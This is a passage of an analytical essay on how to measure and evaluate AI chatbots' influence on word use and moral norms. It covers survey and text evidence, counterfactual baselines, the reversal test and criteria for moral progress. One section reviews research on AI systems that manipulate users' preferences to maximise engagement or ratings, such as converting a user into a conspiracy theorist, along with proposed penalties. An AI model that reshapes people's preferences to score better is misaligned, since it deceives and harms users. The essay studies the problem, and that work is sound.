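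After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. Only local news showed a sudden drop at the release, and variance among the abstracts had already been falling. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped to predict variance in later ones. It did for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the stories (p = 0.002), but not for the news articles (p = 0.114). The evidence from the stories is weaker than such a low p-value would usually provide, because the model used 20 monthly lags with only 83 months of data. The design also has no equivalent of the donor words, so changes in who was writing or what they wrote about could also have contributed.

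The paper's best-known figure, a 21–50% fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a separate experiment. Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. The rewrites kept nearly the same meaning, but their style was usually less varied. The 21–50% range covers only the statistically significant falls, and variance rose in one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. The figure describes what happens when a model rewrites every text in a collection. The loss of variety in the world at large depends on how many texts people have models rewrite, and how heavily.

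A substantial share of web pages now show signs of AI writing or editing. In the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from January 2021 to July 2026. In the final sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. That figure is less representative because Pew found dates on only 10–15% of pages. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake.

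The observed rate of any word in such a collection is a weighted average:

$$r_{observed} = a\,r_{AI} + (1-a)\,r_{human}$$

where $a$ is the share of text that AI wrote. Bestvater and colleagues counted a set of words that AI favours, including "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial", on pages from after ChatGPT's release. The rate went from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. If AI wrote 35% of the text and people still used these words at the old rate, AI would need to use them about 52 times per 10,000 words to explain the entire rise. That is a little over four times the human rate, which is quite possible, so the rise is weak evidence that human writers have changed. The timing is also puzzling. Most of the increase came during 2023, when AI-written pages were still rare, and the rate has grown fairly little since. A change in the kinds of pages in the sample may explain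 part of it.

Unscripted speech is better evidence for a change in human habits than a set of pages with the AI-written ones filtered out. AI detectors are good enough for estimating overall shares, but they are less reliable on single pages. They also work by recognising the patterns of AI writing, so if people pick up those patterns, a detector is more likely to flag their work, and the analyst will throw away the evidence of human change. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the work by Sourati and colleagues, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use AI are starting to write like it. A detector might filter out exactly those people's writing.

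### Why moral norms are harder

The design that worked for "delve" relied on thousands of possible comparison words, monthly data and one dominant model with an unusual vocabulary, none of which are available for studying moral norms.

AI has also affected almost every society. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Bestvater and colleagues, and many of the rest still read AI text. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another problem with comparing users and non-users within a country is that people who choose to use chatbots may have held different views to begin with.

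Chatbot users then influence the people around them. Suppose half the population uses chatbots, which shift users' views by 6 points, and conversation with users shifts everyone else's by 3. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 3 points, although AI has shifted the population's views by an average of 4.5. Even perfect random assignment of individuals wouldn't fix this. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 speakers in which a single source that always used one variant made it more common even among speakers with no link to that source. For norms, this indirect influence may matter more than the direct effect on users, because people have to learn what others expect.

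AI's influence also varies by model. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and the differences were larger among more capable models. If one model leads users to value loyalty more and its successor leads them to value it less, the average effect of the two could be close to zero.

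Frequent model releases give researchers precise dates to work with. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 to study a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It estimated whether the mood and topics of daily posts jumped at that date, and whether their trends changed afterwards. A precise date is useful for studying mood, which can change overnight. But if a moral norm takes five years to shift, many models will be released in that time, and no single release marks when the shift began.

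Experiments avoid some of these problems but also need a baseline. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that value priorities shifted towards personal over social values by 0.31–0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The comparison group read fixed text that was also written by AI, so the result shows what conversation adds to reading, but not how using AI compares with using none. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, so a study that measured values only once would have reached a different conclusion depending on when it measured them. Even the two-week changes in moral judgment that Teng and colleagues found are short compared with how long norms last.

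### Measuring moral norms over time

Repeated surveys are the most direct measure of moral opinion. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans every year since 2001 whether various behaviours are morally acceptable. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five out of 20 behaviours fell by six to nine percentage points between 2025 and 2026. The five included using birth control (now at 83%), gambling (57%) and having a baby outside marriage (58%). This happened while AI use was growing, but Gallup doesn't attribute the falls to AI or to anything else. The long rise in permissive attitudes had also already stalled.

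The survey would also miss small effects. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is about $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points, so a steady change of 1 point a year would take about six years to show up. Fitting a trend to every year's data would detect it somewhat sooner. Roughly one of 20 behaviours would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Five behaviours is more than that, but an unusual sample could shift several answers together.

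The survey also asks respondents only for their own judgments, which can differ from what they believe about everyone else, as with the landlords. To measure the norm, it would have to ask respondents what they think most others do and what most others would criticise.

Text offers longer records and more topics. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, estimated the moral standing of concepts from books published since 1800. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words appearing in similar contexts have similar lists. They averaged the lists for known words of virtue and of vice, then measured how close a concept such as "slavery" was to each average. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the concept's list and $\mathbf{m}_c$ the average for class $c$, the probability of that class is

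$$p(c \mid \mathbf{q}) \propto e^{-\lVert \mathbf{q} - \mathbf{m}_c \rVert}$$

Xie and colleagues repeated this for each decade and found that "slavery" moved towards vice and "democracy" towards virtue. The method sorted known moral words into virtue and vice with 90% accuracy. Its estimates for about 12,000 ordinary words correlated only moderately (0.43) with how pleasant people find them, though pleasantness is an imperfect stand-in for moral approval. Some results look doubtful, such as "cheerfulness" and "seriousness" being among the ten words that moved furthest towards vice over two centuries.

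Decades are far too long a unit for studying AI, but shorter periods leave less text from which to learn each word's meaning. Books and web pages also record what authors and publishers choose to print, which may differ from what most people think. The mixture of human and AI text is a further difficulty. When Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite texts by people whose moral values were known, classifiers became more likely to label the writers as having strong moral concerns, even though the writers' values had not changed. As more people use AI to polish their writing, a text-based measure could show a rise in moral concern when only the wording has changed.

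Observed behaviour is closer to a norm of conduct. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but hostility and toxicity fell. The average fall in toxicity would move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile. Toxicity fell even in comments that appeared human-written, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that conversational norms had shifted.

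Of the studies here, this one comes closest to a causal claim about a norm of conduct. The polarisation occurred mainly among less active users, whose comments showed the most signs of AI help, while more active users mostly became more civil. Wang and colleagues also ran falsification tests, which gave them reason to doubt that the 2022 midterm elections, held three weeks before the release, explain their findings. But they used statistical indicators to classify comments as "human-written", so some of those comments may have had AI help. Comments could also have become more polite because different people were posting or because moderators were removing different comments. And we can't tell from the comments whether users now expect civility from each other.

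### What a credible claim would need

A convincing claim that AI shifted a moral norm would have to meet several conditions:

- The study measures conduct and expectations as well as private opinions, starting before the AI influence and continuing long enough to tell a lasting change from a passing one.
- It establishes which way the models lean on the issue, and how strongly, before looking at what people did. The GPT score does this for words.
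- It has a comparison that AI affected less, such as places where a model arrived later or issues on which models take no consistent side, and it allows for influence that spreads between people.
- Its data come from people, so that a change in AI-written text can't pass for a change in human norms.
- The effect disappears in placebo tests, and rival events such as elections or changes in moderation don't explain it.

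Yakura and colleagues meet most of these for word use. No study discussed here meets them for a moral norm, and no such study seems to exist yet.

An analyst could try to copy the podcast design by scoring moral issues on how far chatbots' answers depart from public opinion, then checking whether opinion moved most on the issues with the highest scores. Issues on which chatbots match the public would serve as donors. The main obstacle is a shortage of issues. Yakura and colleagues had 3,535 words, while Gallup has tracked only 16 behaviours since the early 2000s. With one treated behaviour and 15 donors, the lowest possible p-value in the placebo test is 1/16, or about 0.06. Even a very large effect would miss the usual threshold of 0.05, so the analyst would have to pool several issues or countries.

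A field experiment with whole groups looks more promising. An employer could introduce a writing assistant in randomly chosen offices a year before the others, then survey everyone in both sets of offices, including people who never use the assistant, about how colleagues behave and what they expect of each other. Because whole offices are assigned, the estimate would include the influence of users on non-users in the same office. It would apply only to that assistant and those workplaces, and it would miss anything AI had changed in both groups before the experiment began.

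## Choosing what to compare the new norm with

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on a norm would not settle whether the effect was good or bad. The causal baseline is what the norm would have been without AI, and that norm may itself have been unjustified. Judging whether the change was for better or worse also requires an evaluative baseline, and there are several to choose from.

Take an invented country where surveys track the share of people who think adult children must care for ageing parents at home. The share was 70% before chatbots became common and is 55% now. Suppose that careful research has produced three further estimates:

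- Without AI, the share would be 60%.
- It would be 66% if the developer of the main chatbot had followed another feasible policy, under which the model raises the parents' own wishes whenever a user asks about care.
- It would be 50% if people had first heard good evidence about care homes, costs and carers' health, and discussed it with people who disagreed with them.

The table compares the present share, and the share under the other policy, with each possible baseline.

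| Baseline | Share | Present policy (55%) | Other policy (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm before AI | 70% | 15 points lower | 4 points lower |
| The course without AI | 60% | 5 points lower | 6 points higher |
| The same AI under the other policy | 66% | 11 points lower | no difference |
| The view after informed discussion | 50% | 5 points higher | 16 points higher |
| What the developer was morally required to do | depends on the duty | depends on the duty | depends on the duty |

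AI caused only the 5-point fall from 60% to 55%. A newspaper that reported a 15-point "AI effect" would overstate its effect threefold. A critic of the developer could truthfully say that its choice of policy lowered the figure by 11 points. Someone who trusts informed discussion would say that the norm is still 5 points too strong, and that AI has halved what would otherwise be a 10-point gap.

The ranking of the two policies also changes with the point of comparison. The other policy looks better to anyone who wants to stay near 70%, and much worse to anyone who wants to get near 50%. The two policies are about equally far from the course without AI, on opposite sides of it.

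### Five baselines

The norm before AI is the easiest baseline to establish, because surveys may have recorded it and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI. But many other things have changed since then. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a doctor who slows a patient's worsening disease. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, even though the treatment helped. Immerman concludes that a good baseline must hold outside factors constant, as a medical trial does by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

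In the care example, 10 of the 15 points come from outside factors, which might include smaller families and longer working lives. If AI had instead slowed the fall, leaving the share at 62% today, comparing that with 70% would still make AI look responsible for a loss of 8 points.

Counting only the losses that AI has caused since the earlier state doesn't fix this baseline, because the comparison also has to include what would otherwise have happened. Immerman gives a counterexample. Suppose you push a pedestrian out of the way of a car, and she falls and skins her knee. You caused her to be worse off than she was a moment before, but she is far better off than if you had left her there, and Immerman judges that you benefited her overall.

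The old level still matters because people made plans around it. Parents who expected to live with their children may have saved nothing for a care home. Moving away from 70% harms these parents, whatever the cause, but that doesn't show that 70% was the right level.

Of the five, only the course without AI isolates AI's effect. But "without AI" could mean without any chatbots or without this particular model. If this model had never existed, many of its users would have asked a competitor's model and perhaps received similar advice. The share might then have been 56%, and this model's own effect would be 1 point.

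The course without AI may also have been bad. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how far AI systems may shift people's preferences, but concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. If people in the invented country expect daughters to do nearly all the caring, a model that left the share at exactly 60% would leave that injustice unchanged.

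Comparing the present policy with another feasible one is the most useful approach for a developer or regulator, since neither can bring back a world without chatbots. A policy should count as feasible only if the developer could have adopted it without excessive burden, given what it knew at the time. Otherwise any outcome will look like a failure compared with an imaginary ideal. Many policies still meet that standard, so an analyst can pick one to suit the conclusion. For example, the share of 55% under the present policy is 2 points lower than under a policy that would have led to 57%, but 10 points higher than under one that would have led to 45%.

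The alternative policy may also be slanted. Of the 11 points between 66% and 55%, 5 are a fall caused by the present policy and 6 are a rise that the alternative policy would have caused. Immerman's second condition is that a good baseline replaces the event with a neutral one. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which a man chokes someone he would have dismembered if he hadn't used his anger management techniques. Philosophers call such cases preemption. The choking is better than what he would have done otherwise, but it is plainly a harm. By the same reasoning, a developer can't show that its model is harmless by pointing to a worse policy that it nearly adopted.

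Comparing the new norm with what people would accept after informed discussion is attractive because it gives no special authority to the past or to what would have happened anyway. If half of those who insist on home care do so because they wrongly believe that care homes shorten lives, the home care norm rests partly on a mistake. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which inaccurate folk theories shaped what students wanted from their education, and correcting those theories changed what they wanted.

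But nobody can observe what a whole population would think after such a discussion. An analyst could approximate it by inviting a random sample of people to a few days of briefings and debate, then comparing their views with those of a similar sample who didn't attend. The result would depend on who chose the facts, the speakers and the wording of the question, and well-informed people can still agree on something unjust. The discussion also adds an influence that the population never had. So the 5-point gap between 50% and 55% measures how far the norm is from a possible target, not AI's effect on it.

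Deciding which changes of mind count as informed is also difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies how people's moral preferences shift over time. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which developers should take into account when they align AI with people's views, from changes they might do better to ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind each change. In the care discussion, one participant might drop the duty because she has learned something and another because he is tired of arguing, but a survey would record the same answer from both.

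Finally, one can compare the present norm with what would have happened if the developer had done its moral duty. This is a natural choice for assigning blame. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with the usual course of events, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Similarly, a developer that has always given poor advice on family care shouldn't get much credit for slightly better advice.

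In the care example, this baseline has no number until somebody specifies the developer's duty. If the developer only had to avoid pushing users either way, the number might be close to 60%. If it had to make sure users considered their parents' wishes, the number might be 66%, and if it had to inform users fully, it might be nearer 50%. People who disagreed about the developer's obligations would therefore also disagree about the size of the shift, and even its direction.

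Immerman's main objection is that people can do harm while doing what they ought to do. In his example, a parent is obliged to throw a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, but the rock still harms the dog. People can also break an obligation without harming anyone, for example by doing a smaller favour than they had promised. His third condition is therefore that a baseline must keep harm and obligation separate. Perhaps the developer was obliged to let its model tell exhausted carers about alternatives to home care, but some parents who had counted on living with their children may still lose out.

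### Worse than nothing

Immerman's own proposal meets all three conditions. On his "worse than nothing" account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. The doctor does not harm the patient, because the patient would have declined faster without treatment. The choking and the rock count as harms, because the victim would have been better off if left alone.

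On this account, an owner who lets a dog starve has, in the relevant sense, done nothing to it, so the neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. Immerman accepts this, partly because it preserves the intuition that, other things equal, harming is worse than failing to help. The account also implies that a chatbot that fails to mention a support scheme doesn't harm the carer who needed it, which many people will find hard to accept, even though the developer may still deserve blame.

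Immerman writes about harm to people and dogs, and norms have no welfare to lose, but his conditions are still a useful check on comparisons between norms. Comparing the new norm with the one before AI doesn't hold outside factors constant, the other policy isn't neutral, the developer's duty mixes harm with obligation, and informed discussion introduces something new. The course the norm would have taken without AI meets the conditions best, provided that AI's absence really counts as doing nothing.

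The other baselines are still useful for different questions. Someone choosing between policies should compare 55% with 66%, and someone estimating how many people will have to change their plans should start from 70%. Analysts go wrong when they use the figure for one question to answer another, as when a critic treats the 15-point fall since before AI as proof of what the developer did wrong. Publishing the whole table would make this mistake harder to make.

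### Does a deployed model have a neutral option?

It is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for a chatbot that people already use. Immerman notes that almost everything we do slightly affects others, and he leaves open whether "doing nothing" means doing virtually nothing to a person or neither harming nor benefiting them. The second reading doesn't help much here, because we would need to know which answers harm people before we could identify the baseline for judging whether they do.

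On the first reading, the obvious candidates are hedging and refusing. Suppose a user asks whether she has to take in her ageing mother. A model might hedge by saying that families differ and that it depends on her circumstances. But that answer presents home care as optional, which people who believe in the duty deny. It also suggests to her that others won't criticise her for choosing a care home, and so affects the expectations that sustain the norm.

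If the model refuses to answer, she may think the question is improper or more controversial than she thought, especially if it readily answers when she asks whether to repay a loan. She will probably then ask somebody else. The effect of refusing depends on whom she asks, and on whether she still has anyone to ask after several years of taking such questions to a chatbot.

Reproducing the current split of opinion, for example by stressing the duty in 55% of answers, would not be neutral either. If the norm is already weakening for other reasons, that policy would slow the change, much as the lagging assistants do in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

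The answer also depends on how long a period we consider. Immerman compares an action with doing nothing over the period in which the agent acted. This suggests comparing a single reply with a refusal, and a five-year deployment with never releasing the model, which would have left people with different habits and advisers.

Kanwal and Tran hold that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, and they let the baseline depend on the setting. They suggest that the right comparison might be a human tutor for an educational system, and a conversation with a social worker or a sensible friend for family care. These people have their own slants, so the baseline is a kind of influence that most of us already accept rather than neutrality.

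Still, some answers have much less influence than others. The neutral chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues barely changed participants' moral ratings, although the researchers did not measure what participants thought other people expected. A developer could measure how close to neutral a style of answer is by randomly assigning users to different styles, including refusal, and later surveying their opinions and their expectations of others.

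### Checking for status quo bias

People tend to prefer whatever they already have, so the norm before AI may look better than it was. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

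Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If so, they have to explain why the present value is better than the values on either side of it. Few values are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

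The paper's main example is human intelligence, but the test also works on the care norm. Someone who regrets the fall from 70% to 55% should consider a rise from 70% to 85%. If she would welcome the rise, she believes a stronger duty is better, and the test gives no reason to suspect her of bias. If she thinks 85% would also be worse, she needs to explain why 70% was better than both.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet this challenge, and each has a counterpart for norms:

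- Evolution may have tuned the present value. Generations of trial and error could have tuned a norm in the same way, but conditions change, and what helps a group to survive need not make its members' lives go well.
- The transition may cost more than it gains. For the care norm, the costs include building care homes and supporting parents who didn't save. These are real, but most of them occur once, whereas the benefits of a better norm would continue.
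- The change may be too risky. This only works if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, and people often find losses easier to imagine.
- Perhaps only benefits to people who exist already, or who will exist whatever we do, should count. A defender of the old care norm could add that the parents who lose from the change are alive today and that many who would gain are not yet born.

They also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose care homes begin to close for lack of money, which would push the share who believe in the duty from 70% to 85%. A public campaign permanently weakens the belief just enough to keep the share at 70%. Years later the care homes reopen, which will lower the share to 55%. Should the government run a second campaign to bring it back to 70%? Someone who approved of the first campaign but sees no need for a second has strong reason to think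 that a fall from 70% to 55% would have been good in the first place. Someone who would want both campaigns really does favour 70%.

This version shows that "status quo" can mean either the present level or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In the care example, the first is the norm before AI (70%) and the second is where the norm would have gone without AI (60%). Someone who says AI should have "left things as they were" could mean either.

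Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak, and 15 points is a wide range. They also accept that some present values are worth keeping. If everyone became four inches taller, for example, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit. Shared norms often resemble height in this respect, because people have arranged their lives around what they expect of each other. Equality is another exception, because if sons and daughters now share caring equally, changing the duties of only one sex will make the division less equal.

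The test also considers only consequences, so it can't settle whether a developer had any right to influence the norm. A critic who fails the test may still be correct that the new norm is worse. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they supposed.

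In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel goes further and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. One reason he considers is that it may be rational to favour keeping valuable things that already exist. On that view, a long-standing practice of families living together could deserve some protection even from an equally good replacement. This is a stronger reason than habit for using the 70% baseline, but only if the old practice was valuable.

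### How AI researchers formalised the choice

Engineers face the same problem when they try to build systems that don't manipulate people, because they have to specify which changes in a person's preferences count as manipulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied software that selects posts or videos for each user. A system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues listed some "safe shifts" that they considered unlikely to be harmful and measured how far other changes departed from them, without trying to define bad changes.

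In their model, a list of numbers $u_t$ represents the user's preferences at time $t$, another list $x_t$ represents the item the user chooses, and the product $x_t^T u_t$ measures how much the user values that item. The distance between the preferences that develop under a system $\pi$ and the safe ones is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^T\left(u_t^{\pi} - u_t^{\text{safe}}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is how much users value what they chose under the system, minus how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed safely. A large $D$ means that users are happy with content they would not have liked without the system's influence.

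Carroll and colleagues tried two versions of $u^{\text{safe}}$. One was the user's initial preferences, which correspond to the norm before AI. They called this version "very crude" because preferences also change for ordinary reasons. The other was an estimate of how preferences would develop "naturally", which would ideally mean the preferences of a user who could see and process all the available content. No such user exists, so they used the preferences people would develop if a recommender showed them random items, to approximate having no recommender.

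In tests on simulated users, a system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but the same choices scored −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would have developed with the random recommender. $D$ was therefore 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. Also rewarding the system for staying close to both kinds of safe shift lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score under those preferences to 4.57, which reduced $D$ to 0.71.

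The simulation shows that the penalty works if users behave as the model assumes, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which manipulation would be rewarded. $D$ measures a difference in how much users value the items they chose, so unlike a true distance it can be negative. Measured from the initial preferences, the penalised system's $D$ was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. $D$ also misses any change in users' attitudes to items they never chose.

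A random recommender isn't the same as no recommender, either. If most of the available articles on care defend the traditional duty, showing people articles at random will strengthen it. Treating the two as the same makes even less sense for a chatbot, because nobody would regard advice picked at random as equivalent to no advice.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them. They imagine a user, Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want that, and rates the first step at −100. Once converted, he rates every further conspiracy theory at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him.

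The mathematics alone can't show what is wrong with this. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can change the story without changing the structure of the problem, and the influence may then seem desirable. Bob could, for instance, be a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. They compared eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
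|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's, at the end | Any change that the person ends up endorsing is justified |
| Initial reward | The person's, at the start | Early views can become locked in |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course |
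| Constrained real-time reward | The person's, at each moment, but the AI may not alter how it develops | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, now, ignoring the future | Clickbait can still come out best |
| Privileged reward | One chosen as correct | Somebody has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

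Three of these closely resemble the baselines for norms. Initial reward corresponds to the norm before AI, and natural shifts reward corresponds to the course the norm would have taken without AI. Privileged reward is closest to informed discussion, since one could choose the preferences a person would have with better information. Even a well-chosen set of preferences can have odd results. Derek, another of the paper's imagined users, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

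None of the five baselines corresponds to final reward, which would mean judging the new norm by the opinions of people who have already adopted it. This standard is easy to use without noticing, and under it any sufficiently persuasive AI would count as improving every norm it changed.

ParetoUD is the proposal of Carroll and colleagues themselves. The system may influence a person only if every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction:

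$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \ge EU_{\theta}(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_{\theta}$ is the expected total rating according to $\theta$, and $\pi_{noop}$ is a policy of doing nothing. If several policies pass, the designer picks one that no other policy improves on for some preferences without doing worse for others. Bob's original preferences rule out the conversion, as they should, but a single conflicting set of preferences can also rule out much useful help.

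Like Immerman's account, this definition has to specify what doing nothing would mean. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that $\pi_{noop}$ is difficult to specify in practice. They suggest treating that difficulty as a reason for extra caution about influence, which seems right for chatbots. They conclude that designers must either be so conservative that they risk favouring inaction, or make contestable moral judgments about which influence is acceptable.

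Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and try to limit the amount. They compare a system $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$ and measure the gap between the preferences expected under each:

$$\Delta_{\theta}(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. They then set a budget $B$ for the gaps added up over time, and a cap $\delta_{max}$ on the gap at each step:

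$$\sum_t \Delta_{\theta}(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_{\theta}(t) \le \delta_{max} \text{ for all } t$$

Suppose the care norm differs from where it would have been without AI by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points in successive years. The total is 15 and the largest gap is 5, so a developer with a budget of 20 for the total and a cap of 5 on the gap is within both limits. If the gap stays at 5, though, the total reaches 20 in the sixth year and exceeds the budget in the seventh, even though the AI has had no further effect since the fifth. The budget therefore limits how long an effect lasts as well as how big it gets, which may be sensible for norms.

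Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. A jump of 5 points in the first year would satisfy it, and so would a gradual rise to 5. Limiting speed would require a cap on the difference between one year's gap and the next.

They leave the choice of $\pi_0$ open, and that choice can reverse which policies are allowed. If change is measured from the course without AI, a cap of 5 points would allow the present policy on family care and forbid the other one, which leads to a gap of 6. If change is measured from the old level of 70%, the same cap would do the reverse. The limits also don't depend on whether a change is an improvement, so moving people 5 points closer to their informed view counts as much toward the cap as moving them 5 points away.

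Kanwal and Tran add other requirements to deal with this. One is that people should endorse how things went, judged by their preferences at the end. This has the same weakness as final reward. Another is that AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. This is more promising because we can often check a factual error without first deciding which norm is better.

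### From one person's preferences to a shared norm

These measures describe one person and one system. Carroll and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that their model could easily be adapted to societies by replacing one person's preferences with a group's combined preferences. Kanwal and Tran are more cautious. They say people's preferences develop together, with indirect effects that can't be reduced to separate individuals. When applied to norms, the measures leave out several things.

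The first is a comparison group that AI hasn't influenced. Because chatbot users influence the people around them, non-users' views don't show what users would have thought without AI. A budget that measured each user against non-users would understate the effect on users and miss the effect on non-users.

Averages can also hide a split. If AI made half the population firmly committed to home care and the other half firmly opposed, the average might not move, and a measure based on it would show no influence. Yet the population would no longer share a norm, and parents and children could no longer rely on having the same expectations.

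Small individual changes can also add up to a large collective one. Suppose families keep to the duty only as long as they think at least 60% of their neighbours do. If each person's estimate fell from 61% to 59%, the change would be well within any reasonable cap, but it could end the norm.

The comparison also depends on whose preferences count. ParetoUD gives a veto to every set of preferences that one person might have. If each member of a society had a veto, hardly any influence on a contested norm would pass, because someone nearly always prefers things as they were. Combining everyone's preferences into one set avoids the vetoes, but somebody then has to decide how much weight to give parents who need care relative to the children who would provide it. Over a long period, the society's membership also changes, and people who grew up with chatbots have no preferences from before AI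 to go back to.

Above all, a measure of a norm needs to include what people believe others think, as well as what they think themselves. Suppose 55% of people today believe in a duty to care for parents at home, but people estimate on average that 68% do. Without AI, the figures would have been 60% and 69%. AI has then lowered support for the duty by 5 points, but the average estimate of that support by only 1. Most people who send a parent to a care home will still expect disapproval, so the norm may hold for years.

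## Judging whether the new norm is morally better

Comparing a norm with its baselines can't show whether the change is good. In the invented country, AI caused a 5-point drop in support for the duty to care for parents at home. Whether this was progress or regress depends on whether the duty was too demanding. Judging that requires a moral criterion, and the criteria philosophers have proposed can classify the same change differently.

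### Criteria for moral progress

Utilitarians use a single measure, overall happiness. Suppose the weaker duty raises the wellbeing of 1,000 carers by 2 points each on a ten-point scale and lowers that of 800 parents by 2 points each. The total rises by 2,000 − 1,600 = 400 points, so the change is progress. If the parents lost 3 points each, the total would fall by 400 and the change would be regress. This criterion specifies what to measure, but it allows a large enough gain for carers to outweigh any loss to parents.

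The philosopher Peter Singer asks instead whether people have widened the circle of beings they are morally concerned about. On his account, Western societies progressed as their concern grew from families and tribes to nations and then to humanity, and they should now extend it to most animals and to future generations. This test explains why abolishing slavery was progress, but it helps little in judging the care duty, because parents and children are already inside the circle.

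Buchanan and Powell add that a wider moral circle isn't always better. Concern for everyone could weaken people's commitments to their own group too much. People can also widen the circle by mistake, as when they attribute human powers to an unconscious object, and the error may harm real people. Still, Buchanan and Powell think wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one. If chatbots persuaded people that chatbots have interests, the circle would grow, but this would be progress only if the belief were true.

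Martha Nussbaum rejects single measures and lists ten central capabilities, which are freedoms to do and be things in important areas of life. They include bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. She holds that governments should secure at least a minimum of each for everyone. If the care duty weakens, a daughter who can now keep her job gains control over her environment, while a father who now eats alone loses affiliation. The list provides no way to weigh her gain against his loss, so the result is often mixed. Sauer and colleagues still prefer a framework with several dimensions, because focusing on one can lead people to overlook the others, but they accept that empirical research may need a single criterion.

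Others reason from cases that most people already agree on. Buchanan and Powell start with changes such as the decline of slavery, the growing recognition of women's equal rights and the end of the cruellest punishments, and count it against a theory if it can't account for them. An analyst can borrow this method by asking which agreed case a new norm resembles, but a contested norm usually resembles several. A weaker care duty resembles both the release of women from compulsory domestic work and the abandonment of people who can't look after themselves. According to Sauer and colleagues, some critics object that the method takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas.

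### Moralization and demoralization

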